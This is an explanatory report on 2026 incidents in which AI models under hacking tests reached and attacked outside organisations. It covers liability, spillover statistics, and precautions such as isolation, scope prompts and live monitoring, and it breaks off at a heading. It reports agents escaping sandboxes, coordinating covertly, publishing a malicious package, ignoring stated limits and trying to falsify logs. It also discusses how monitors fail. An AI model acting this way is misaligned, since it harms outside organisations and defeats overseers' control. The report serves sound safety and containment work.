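A tester cannot lose more than it owns, so it may ignore any harm beyond that amount. Suppose a firm worth $50 million could spend $1 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion loss to outsiders from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm. But the firm could pay at most $50 million in damages, so the precaution would save it only $250,000 in expected payments, and it skips the precaution.

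The largest developers could probably pay for a breach like Hugging Face's. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A small external evaluator could pay far less. In its lawsuit, California also warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, which could cost more than even a large company could cover.

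Compulsory insurance is one reply, because an insurer can pay up to the policy limit even if the tester is bankrupt. The insurer also has its own reason to check the tester's precautions. In the earlier example with the $10 million loss, a premium equal to the expected cost would be $500,000 without monitoring and $100,000 with it. The tester would save $400,000 in premiums by spending $200,000 on monitoring.

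The insurance market may not be ready for this role. Insurers wrote their cyber policies with human attackers in mind, and Foley Hoag advises organisations to check whether theirs exclude losses caused by AI or cover damage that their own AI does to others. The firm expects insurers to demand evidence of containment and possibly to raise premiums or narrow coverage. Insurers also have little data for setting prices because only a few spillovers are known. A badly set premium could reward the wrong precautions or make cautious testers pay for reckless ones.

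A compensation fund could help when the loss exceeds a tester's insurance or nobody can identify the tester. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar arrangement for the American nuclear industry. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's coverage, all operators contribute to a common pool. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, so others must bear any losses above the cap. A fund for AI tests would need to charge careless testers more, or recover money from them afterwards, because a flat fee would give each tester little reason to be more careful. The fund also wouldn't help outsiders who never discovered the harm.

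### Whether liability would deter useful tests

Strict liability could stop tests that are worth running. In the first invented example, a tester with live monitoring has an expected cost of $300,000 under strict liability and $200,000 under negligence. If the test is worth $250,000 to the tester, it will run the test only under negligence.

The better outcome depends on how much the test benefits everyone else. If it produces a public warning worth another $200,000, its total value is $450,000, and strict liability prevents a test that society should want. If it helps only the tester, its total value is less than its total cost, and strict liability rightly prevents it. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence is therefore most convincing for tests whose findings reach the public, and weaker for tests that mainly help a company improve its product.

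Supporters of strict liability can reply that governments should pay for useful warnings separately. A grant could cover part of the cost of a test if the tester shared its results, and the tester would still be liable for any harm. AISI already provides warnings at public expense. But liability may be a weaker incentive for a government institute than for a company, because taxpayers would probably pay the damages and staff do not keep the money they save by skipping a precaution.

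The threat of lawsuits and large damages could also discourage testers from searching thoroughly for their own mistakes. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and then told the affected organisations, which gave them information they could use against the company. Ramakrishnan considers the weaker incentive to search a serious flaw because society relies heavily on developers to discover new risks, and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

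Some legal advice favours keeping records over staying silent. Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies record why they reduced a safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision, since a documented assessment can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. This defence gives testers a reason to think carefully before a test, but little reason to look for harm afterwards. Courts or legislatures could reduce penalties for testers that promptly report harm to outsiders, while still requiring them to compensate the victims in full. Ramakrishnan concludes that no adjustment to liability will be enough, and that government institutions or credible independent experts need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

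## How often tests reach outsiders, and how bad it could get

How strictly testers should contain their models depends partly on how often tests reach outsiders. Irregular describes its incidents as a fault that affected a very small fraction of its runs. AISI thinks the risk is changing, and warns that the kind of behaviour its agents showed could become more common as models improve. The published rates seem to support both views.

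| Source and tests | Runs that affected or targeted outsiders | Rate per run | How the models got a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking tests, July count | 6 of 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 | Testers left it open by mistake |
| Irregular, "advanced simulations" | No total published | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Testers left it open by mistake |
| METR, on OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | About 700 of tens of thousands | Roughly 0.7–7% | Agents broke out |
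| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% | Testers granted it |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% | Testers granted it |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 3% | Testers granted it |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | Testers granted it |

### Why the rates differ

AISI's overall rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, so a pooled rate (16 runs in 141,128, or about 1 in 8,800) would be far too high for Anthropic's tests and far too low for AISI's.

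Internet access explains much of the gap. Every agent in AISI's test had it, whereas Anthropic's total covers all the runs in which Claude could have obtained it, including any in which Claude never found the connection or had no use for it. The rate depends heavily on which total is used. When Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and the search confirmed seven affected runs. That is 1 in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts, or 1 in 69 million of all transcripts. Neither figure is a good estimate for hacking tests, because the search also covered training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

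The tasks also differed in length. The incidents in Irregular's exercises usually came late in long runs, and a short exercise ends before a model gets that far. A rate per hour of connected work would be more useful than a rate per run, which would rise as models took on longer tasks even if the hourly rate stayed the same.

Some models are also more prone to this behaviour than others. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to it in AISI's test, and the runs had been independent, there would have been only about a 2% chance of GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for at most one of the ten affected runs. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents used accounts that another had left behind. But Mythos 5 also stood out in later experiments. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that it began the attack on the open-source project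 in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

Finally, the testers searched differently and counted different things. AISI had few enough runs that experts could check the results of its automated scan by hand, and it included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search its transcripts and counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Its July search also missed the seventh affected run.

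Anthropic's count also leaves out milder effects on outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact, but a count of every unauthorised effect on an outsider would include many of them if they happened during tests.

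AISI's 8% rate, by contrast, is probably too high for its internet-connected tests in general, because all 122 runs come from the one test that went wrong. If AISI's search of its past tests found, say, 2,000 earlier runs with internet access and no incident, its overall rate would be about 0.5%.

Irregular's figure is the hardest to interpret because it is only an upper limit. The Record reports criticism that Irregular disclosed less than AISI about the number and nature of its incidents. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of wording its account to make several compromises sound like one. Irregular's figure also overlaps with Anthropic's, so the two rates are not independent evidence that spillovers are rare.

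### From one run to a whole campaign

A small chance per run can become a substantial chance over a whole test campaign. Irregular says that testing before a release typically involves at least thousands of simulations. If each run has a chance *p* of affecting an outsider, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500, a campaign of 5,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident, and ten such campaigns would have an 88% chance. At 1 in 10,000, the top of Irregular's range, a single campaign would have a 39% chance. Ten runs with Mythos 5 under the conditions of AISI's test would be enough for a 90% chance.

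A developer could therefore truthfully say that almost none of its runs affect outsiders, even though the public could expect an incident every year or two from that developer alone. The number of incidents matters more to outsiders than the number of harmless runs.

### When runs share the same fault

The formula assumes that runs go wrong independently of one another, but in 2026 they did not. Anthropic's seven affected runs came from four scenarios with the same unintended internet connection. One of those scenarios also led models from OpenAI and Meta to the same outsider. The seven runs are therefore closer to one mistake with several consequences than to seven separate accidents.

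In an invented example, a campaign consists of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each. One scenario in 940 has a fault, and 4% of runs in a faulty scenario reach an outsider. The average rate is still 1 in 23,500 runs. But the chance of any incident in the campaign is about 5%, rather than the 19% it would be if the runs were independent, because most campaigns contain no faulty scenario. When a campaign does contain one, about four runs can be expected to reach an outsider, possibly the same outsider each time.

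If five developers use the same 50 scenarios, the chance that at least one has an incident stays at about 5%, compared with 23% if each designed its own scenarios with the same fault rate. But a single fault in the shared scenarios could send about 20 runs to the same outsider. Sharing also means that checking a scenario once protects every developer that uses it.

Runs can also influence one another directly, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board. The attack on Hugging Face would count as about 700 events if each run were counted, or as one event if the whole attack were. A tester planning a similar campaign would need to know the chance that another set of agents would find a way to communicate, and neither count provides it.

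### What a clean record can prove

The upper limit that applies to a series of failed escape attempts also applies to a tester's record without incidents. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that its rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs, or 60 campaigns of 5,000 runs each. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so 300,000 runs at that price would cost about $50 million. The developer would probably replace the model before the tester finished.

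METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its tests. How reassuring this is depends on how many runs METR scanned. If it scanned 3,000, for example, the upper limit on the rate of such hacking would be 1 in 1,000 runs, more than 20 times the rate Anthropic found.

The rule also assumes that the tester would notice every incident. If a search finds only three out of four incidents, as Anthropic's first search did, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n, and the tester needs 400,000 clean runs instead of 300,000. Reusing scenarios weakens the evidence much more. If all 300,000 runs used the same 50 scenarios, the tester would learn a lot about those scenarios but little about new ones. The relevant sample size would be 50, and the upper limit on the share of new scenarios with a dangerous fault would be about 6%.

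### The harm so far

The known harm from the 2026 tests is mostly exposed data and credentials, and outsiders' staff time. *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, from IBM, which sells security services, puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million and of a breach that involves AI at $6 million. As a rough estimate, if each of the three incidents in Anthropic's July count had cost $5 million, the total would be $15 million, or about $106 for each of the 141,006 runs. At that rate, a campaign of 5,000 runs would have an expected cost to outsiders of about $530,000. This may be too high, because criminals usually try to profit from a breach, while Claude was looking only for a flag.

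But the harm could easily have been greater, and not only in AISI's near misses. At Hugging Face, one agent decided not to delete or reboot the company's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", although it kept using its unauthorised access, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Hugging Face avoided that damage partly because the agent held back, and OpenAI had no control that was certain to prevent it.

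### A credible worst case

A much larger loss would most plausibly come through software that many organisations install. Mythos 5 took the first steps towards this twice in 2026, with its package on the Python registry and its code for an open-source project. If either had reached a widely used program, one run could have affected thousands of organisations.

Earlier attacks show how far such damage can spread. In 1988 the self-copying program in the Morris case infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day. In 2017 the NotPetya attack spread from a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, causing an estimated $10 billion in damage. As far as testers have reported, no model in the 2026 incidents released software that copied itself from one victim to the next. A loss on NotPetya's scale would require such software, which attackers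 have released before.

More speculatively, a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. It would need to steal its own weights, find enough computing power to run them, and avoid being shut down. Anthropic says Claude did not try to copy itself out in any of the three incidents the company reported in July, and nothing in the other accounts suggests that a model succeeded.

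### Why a small sample says little about rare, large losses

If one run in 10 million caused a $10 billion loss, that would add $1,000 to the expected cost of every run, more than nine times the $106 from ordinary breaches. Yet a sample of 141,006 runs would have a 98.6% chance of including no such loss, so a tester's record would almost certainly look the same whether or not this danger existed.

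By the rule of three, 141,006 runs without a catastrophe only rule out a catastrophe rate above about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a $10 billion loss would add more than $200,000 to the expected cost of each run. Nobody has shown that the risk is anywhere near this high, and it probably isn't, but the count of runs alone cannot exclude it. A regulator that relied on the average loss so far could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

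An investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, because we cannot tell from one incident how many smaller incidents will come before a disaster.

### Whether better behaviour offsets greater ability

If newer models were much less willing to attack outsiders, spillovers could become rarer even as models became better at hacking. Anthropic tested this willingness by putting eight models into simulated versions of the incidents. In one set of tests, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside its scope. In another, models doing ordinary programming work could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox.

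| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results show a clear improvement, apart from Mythos 5. On the hacking tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That looks more like a partial return to earlier levels after one unusually reckless model than a steady improvement.

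The rates in both sets of results are probably higher than they would be in a normal test, because the automated system that ran the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. But Mythos 5 had drawn the same conclusion on the real internet. According to Kumari, AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person who had no part in the test.

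Training can also undo the progress. None of the eight models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. The research model that led the real attack was experimental too. Good results from a released model are therefore weak evidence of how the experimental models that a developer tests in the same year will behave.

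Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the behaviour seen in its incidents. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved without going out of scope. It has since added one, but a model that passes may still fail in a situation nobody has thought to test.

As models become more capable, fewer sandboxes can contain them and fewer outsiders can resist them. The affected Claude models needed an open connection and poorly protected targets, whereas OpenAI's agents got through a validated sandbox and GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened simulated network.

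The risk depends on how often a model tries to attack an outsider, how often it succeeds, and how much damage follows. If a new model is 60% less likely to try but five times as likely to succeed, successful attacks become twice as frequent. Behaviour would have to improve faster than ability to keep the risk from rising.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. Their review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. If they are right, the risk will not stay low as abilities grow unless safeguards and training improve considerably.

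On this evidence, it is reasonable to treat spillovers as a growing hazard because tasks are getting longer, runs more numerous and models more capable. Most runs are harmless, and nobody has established that the rate of spillovers is rising. Sealing tests off from outside systems could still make the hazard shrink.

### What data would settle the matter

To find out whether the hazard is growing, testers would need to publish comparable figures for each model:

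- the number of runs and distinct scenarios, and the hours that models spent with a working internet connection
- every attempt to act on an outsider's systems, including failed ones, under a common definition
- the share of incidents that the search would miss, which testers could estimate by planting known examples among the transcripts
- the outsider's losses, including staff time

Failed attempts are especially useful to track because they are more common than successful ones, so a change in their rate would show up sooner. Testers could also run successive models through the same scenarios on a sealed copy of part of the internet, and record how often each model attacks an outsider and how often it succeeds. If successful attacks per hour rose from one model to the next, the hazard would be growing even if attempts became rarer. The models might realise they were using a copy, so testers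 would need to compare the results with records from real incidents.

It isn't practical to run enough tests to measure the rate of a one-in-10-million disaster. Investigators would instead have to study what each model could have done with the access it gained. At Hugging Face, they could estimate how many customers would have lost data if an agent had deleted the infrastructure, and how many would have installed altered files before anyone noticed if an agent had tampered with them.

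## What each precaution prevents, and what it costs the measurement

Testers can work out which precautions would have prevented the 2026 incidents without knowing the exact spillover rate. It is harder to tell whether a test with those precautions still measures what it should. Some precautions, such as checking a connection or a company name before a run, leave the model's task unchanged. Others remove something a real attacker would have, such as internet access. How much live monitoring affects the measurement depends on how often it stops a run by mistake.

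No single measure would have prevented every incident. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. If two barriers each fail in 1 run in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in only 1 run in a million. But one mistake can disable both, so OpenAI now wants its controls to be independent as well as overlapping.

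### Checking isolation before every run

An isolation check confirms that the test machines can reach only what the testers intend. It would have caught the open connection in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before each evaluation, but one evaluation may include thousands of runs. Checking before every run is safer because the configuration can change between runs. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap.

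A one-minute automated check would add only about 83 hours of machine time to a campaign of 5,000 runs, and hardly any delay if the checks ran in parallel. The check does not affect the model's score because the task stays the same.

Anthropic's experience suggests that such faults are not unusual. After its incidents, the company used automated monitors to search the records of its recent internal tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

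A routine check finds only the faults that testers know to look for, so it would not have revealed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server. To find unknown flaws, testers can attack their own barriers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models now continually try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. This takes staff time and computing power, and it carries some risk. Three US agencies advise using AI for such work only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

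Testers also need to isolate runs from one another. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the package server, which was enough for them to set up their first message board. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that each run starts in a fresh environment. This also makes the score more accurate if the test is meant to show what one model can do alone, because no agent can build on another's work. Isolating runs would not have stopped the AISI agent that left messages for others on a public website. Preventing that requires limits on internet access.

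### Checking that the task can be solved

Testers can confirm that a task has a solution by completing it themselves or by running a prepared solution. Anthropic asks outside testers to do this because agents that cannot finish a task often look for other ways to complete it.

In OpenAI's figures for ExploitGym, a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as a solved one. Some of this difference may be because agents work longer on hard tasks.

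When an exercise has a known solution, the check improves the measurement, because testers no longer conclude that a model is weak when the task is broken. The choice is harder for tests at the limit of current ability. ExploitGym warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, but if testers removed all 198 unsolved tasks, they would also lose any that a stronger model might solve. They could instead keep these tasks and run them only in the strictest isolation.

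Testers could also let the model report that a task seems broken. Anthropic's research model took a similar option every time in replays, and OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. A model with this option might give up on tasks it could have solved, and the test would then understate its ability. Testers can estimate this effect by offering the same option on tasks they know are solvable.

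Checking the target beforehand does not help if it fails later, as happened with two of the Claude models. Software could end the run when the target stops responding. This would not weaken the measurement, because the run could no longer produce a valid result.

Checking and repairing tasks in bulk can be slow. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. A set of dangerous-capability tests is usually much smaller, so the same work should take less time.

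### Checking fictional names against real domains

A name check would have prevented the incident in which models from several developers attacked the same company. Irregular normally makes this check when it creates an exercise, but now says testers should repeat it before each run because people register new domains all the time.

The check should cover similar names as well as exact matches. In one of Irregular's runs, a model moved on to a site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials there that someone had posted publicly.

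An automated search can check in seconds whether a fictional company's name is already taken, and replacing a taken name doesn't make the test less realistic if the new one is equally plausible. Internet standards also reserve some domain endings, such as ".test", that nobody can register. Using one rules out a clash with a real domain, but a model may detect from the ending that it is being tested and behave differently. Testers can avoid this problem by registering the fictional company's domain themselves.

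Name checks are a backup for isolation. If Irregular's exercise had been offline, the shared name would have done no harm.

### Stating scope as an instruction

Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in a prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, but the statement would then be false and give the model a reason to think that the real systems it finds are simulated. Irregular's prompts included this kind of statement.

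Anthropic also wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. A fuller prompt might have prevented some of what happened in AISI's test, but AISI later found that Mythos 5 often ignored such information.

Writing the scope takes a few minutes. The scope can make the test less realistic if it reveals something the model is supposed to discover, such as which machine holds the valuable data. Testers can usually avoid this by giving the boundary of the whole simulated network without describing what is inside.

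Telling models what is off limits had mixed results in the incidents. An explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in every replay, but a reminder had much less effect on Mythos 5 after only three turns, and agents in ExploitGym looked for ways around a rule they had clearly understood. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber agency, cautions in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI similarly says containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. A clear scope is worth having because it has almost no downside, but testers still need barriers that work when the model ignores it.

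### Keeping records and telling outsiders

Records help testers find a spillover and warn the outsider, but do not prevent it. Anthropic could identify its incidents months later because it had kept the transcripts. A quick warning lets an outsider replace stolen credentials before anyone else uses them.

Outsiders have sometimes waited a long time for a warning. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, lists several delays from 2026. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to police. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. Some of these cases may not have involved dangerous-capability tests, but outsiders need the same warning either way.

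Testers can save time by deciding beforehand who will contact outsiders and how quickly. The plan should also cover notifying the model's developer. OpenAI, whose model was also involved in AISI's incident, says AISI discovered the incident on 28 July but did not tell the company until 3 August.

Evaluators may need to keep more than transcripts. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, another opinion article, argues that a client should be able to ask months later whether its tests used a faulty configuration. To answer, the evaluator must have recorded which version of the environment each run used and what had changed since the last one. These records would be especially useful when several developers use the same exercise, as Irregular's customers did.

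Keeping these records does not affect the model's task. The main burdens are storage and security, because transcripts may contain working credentials and methods of attack. Irregular wants testers and developers to agree in advance on how to share them. Testers should also keep the records where the model cannot change them. Agents in ExploitGym tried to falsify their records, but OpenAI found no attempt that had altered the logs its graders and monitors received.

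### Removing internet access by default

A test with no path to the internet would have protected outsiders in every 2026 incident. This requires disconnecting both the model and any supporting service it can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection, but their package server did, and the company has since removed it from the environment it uses for such tests.

Anthropic now expects hacking tests to run offline by default, while AISI requires testers to justify internet access. OpenAI goes further by running its frontier training without live internet access, because it does not think current alignment methods, monitoring and internet security are good enough to allow that access.

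How much realism a test loses without internet access depends on what the model would have used the internet for. Testers can install any tools it needs beforehand and provide copies of technical manuals or lists of known flaws. But some attacks rely on outside services or on deceiving people, which testers would have to simulate. Simulated people may respond less convincingly than real ones, so a test of deception probably loses more realism than a test of breaking into a network.

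Testers must also guess which tools a model will need. If they leave out an important one, the model may fail for a reason that would not stop an attacker. A missing tool may matter less for the strongest models, since both OpenAI models built their own tools in Zero Energy. A weaker model that depends on existing tools could look less dangerous than it is.

No tester has published a comparison of the same model's scores with and without internet access. Testers could safely estimate the difference by recording every blocked request during an offline test. If failed runs contained many requests for the same tool or document, testers could add it and repeat those runs. If the scores barely changed, that would be evidence that the lack of internet access had not lowered them much.

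### Approved sites and local copies

Some testers let a model reach only approved sites. The US agencies recommend keeping the list of sites strict and routing all access through a gateway that the tester monitors. This keeps the test more realistic than blocking the internet completely, and it would have kept the Claude models away from the companies they attacked.

But limiting a model to approved sites does not by itself limit what it does there, and those sites belong to outsiders too. AISI's most serious incident took place on GitHub, which a tester might well approve because so many tools come from there. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on a registry that programmers use every day.

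An approved site can also spoil the measurement. The testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using a list of approved sites meant for maintaining software packages. The list blocked most of the web but allowed GitHub, where the model read the test's answer key, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*.

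Local copies let testers leave out the answers, and a model that changes a copy does not change the original. Every model also sees the same material, which makes scores easier to compare. But the copies take time to prepare and may go out of date, which matters if a task depends on a recently discovered flaw.

In a related arrangement, OpenAI limits high-risk work to a service that supplies stored copies of internet material, according to its technical report. Other research may sometimes use the same service to fetch live pages. The service is useful only if it is well protected, because the package server had also been a controlled route to outside material.

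### OpenAI's 100-fold result

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reported in August that, in preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model used the company's production setup. This setup includes a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) and the software that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI normally gives research models shorter, more generic instructions.

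This is the largest improvement any developer has reported from a single change, and it did not require retraining the model. But "could fall" may describe the best case, and OpenAI has not published the original rate or the number of runs. Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough on its own. If 1 run in 100 had compromised infrastructure before, the new rate would be 1 in 10,000, and a large campaign would still have a substantial chance of an incident.

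The production setup also changes what the test measures. OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its coding tool, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. A model that follows them may not attempt an attack it could carry out. The test then shows how the model behaves for an ordinary customer, but a dangerous-capability test is supposed to show what it could do for someone who removed those instructions, as an attacker with an open-weight model can do by writing the system prompt.

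The production filters that block hacking requests would interfere even more with the measurement. OpenAI says these filters would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe.

OpenAI has not reported whether the production setup also lowered the models' ExploitGym scores. If the scores stayed the same, testers could use that setup with little loss of accuracy in measuring ability. If they fell sharply, testers would have to choose between safer behaviour and a better estimate of ability. Testers could try to avoid that choice by adding only the instructions about outsiders to a research prompt, then checking whether the model still solved as many tasks.

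Testers can also run both setups and report the results separately, much as Bowen and colleagues recommend for safeguards in general. The run with the research prompt would still need strong isolation, because the model is more likely to go out of scope in that run.

OpenAI tried another production safeguard, its "auto-review" system, on records of the incident. Before a model takes an action that needs special permission, a second model examines it. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. A reviewer like this doesn't change the tested model's instructions, so it should distort the score less, provided it can tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

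### Live monitoring and false alarms

A live monitor follows a run as it happens and raises an alarm or stops the run if the model goes out of scope. After the incidents, NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse said that relying on detecting them once they had happened would not be enough. A good monitor might have stopped AISI's main agent on the first day. It could also have caught the Claude models, whose runs went unnoticed for weeks or months.

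OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring, so the result may overstate how well the system would catch a different kind of attack.

Monitors struggle because so few runs go wrong. Assume that 1 run in 10,000 goes out of scope, and that a monitor catches 99% of these runs but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 1 million runs:

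- 100 runs go out of scope, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 runs stay in scope, and the monitor wrongly flags 9,999 of them.

The monitor therefore raises about 101 false alarms for each true one. This ratio depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows for a monitor that catches 99% of out-of-scope runs in every case.

| Runs that go out of scope | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms for each true one |
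|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | About 5,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |
| 8%, as in AISI's July test | 1% | About 0.1 |

The first row may be closest to today's tools, since Irregular says they flag most of a model's legitimate attacks. The last row is more hopeful. In a test as dangerous as AISI's, even an imperfect monitor would be right about nine times out of ten.

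Reviewing false alarms takes staff time. In a campaign of 5,000 runs, a 1% error rate produces about 50 false alarms. Reviewing these at half an hour each would take 25 hours, which a small team could manage within the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular usually has. At a 50% error rate, it would take 1,250 hours.

Reviewers may also start to dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long.

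A monitor's error rate per action must be low, because one run can include hundreds of actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of actions and its errors are independent, it will flag about 95% of harmless runs with 300 actions. To flag only 1% of those runs, it can wrongly flag at most about 1 action in 30,000.

A second monitor could check each alarm. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, there would be about one false alarm for each true one, and the pair would still catch 98% of out-of-scope runs. Two similar AI models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

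Monitoring is also easier when it checks which addresses the model contacts, because an attack on a test machine can look just like an attack on a real one except for the address. In an offline test, any outside connection is suspicious, whatever the model is trying to do. Anthropic tells testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and allows monitoring by simple rules as well as by AI models. The US agencies suggest placing "canaries" in an environment, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. A model working within its scope should have no reason to touch one, so false alarms should be rare.

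Stopping runs by mistake can distort the score. Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 tasks, but a monitor wrongly ends 10 of the runs that would have succeeded because the attacks look alarming. The score falls to 50%. If testers leave out the stopped runs, the score is 50 out of 90, or 56%, which is still too low. Pausing a run until a person clears it would preserve the result but add some delay.

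### How quickly someone must be able to stop a run

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received a correct alert on 27 June but let the run continue. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds and to stop every run of a certain type at once. The Australian guidance advises testers to rehearse their emergency shutdown to check that it works.

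Half an hour would have been fast enough for some incidents, such as AISI's, where the main agent worked for days. But outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour, and some might have done so before a person had read an alert and decided what to do.

The monitor needs to stop actions like publishing software before they happen. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal tests checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In its riskier training environments, Anthropic uses a modified version designed not to encourage models to evade the monitor.

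### What the testers have adopted

Anthropic, AISI, OpenAI and Irregular are making similar reforms, but their plans differ in detail. The table compares what each has published.

| Precaution | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, with exceptions if testers can reliably stop a bad run | Only with a specific reason, and under finer controls | Stored copies only for high-risk work | Regards controlled access as critical at times |
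| Isolation | Verified before each evaluation, after the model has probed the sandbox | Limits set in advance on the assumption that a model may exceed its task | Two separate layers of network isolation, with continual attacks by its own models | Stronger containment, and a team to challenge its assumptions |
| Broken tasks | Testers confirm that a solution exists | Testers check the instructions and the intended solution | Models learn to report broken tasks or stop | No specific measure announced |
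| Scope | Written into every prompt as instructions | Redesigned tests | Under review for outside testers | Set-up documented and agreed with each customer |
| Monitoring | Ends the run and alerts a person | Flags or blocks actions as they happen | Alerts staff, who pause the run if in doubt | More manual review and better tools |

Anthropic's practices are the most specific, but they do not cover how to notify outsiders. OpenAI promised to review notification for its own external testers, as well as how it assesses requests for internet access.

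The reforms took time. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and, with help from the NCSC, resumed most of its testing only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays" to its research. Yet Zero Energy, which AISI ran after its reforms, shows that a well-protected test of a strong model can still be informative.

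### Shared standards

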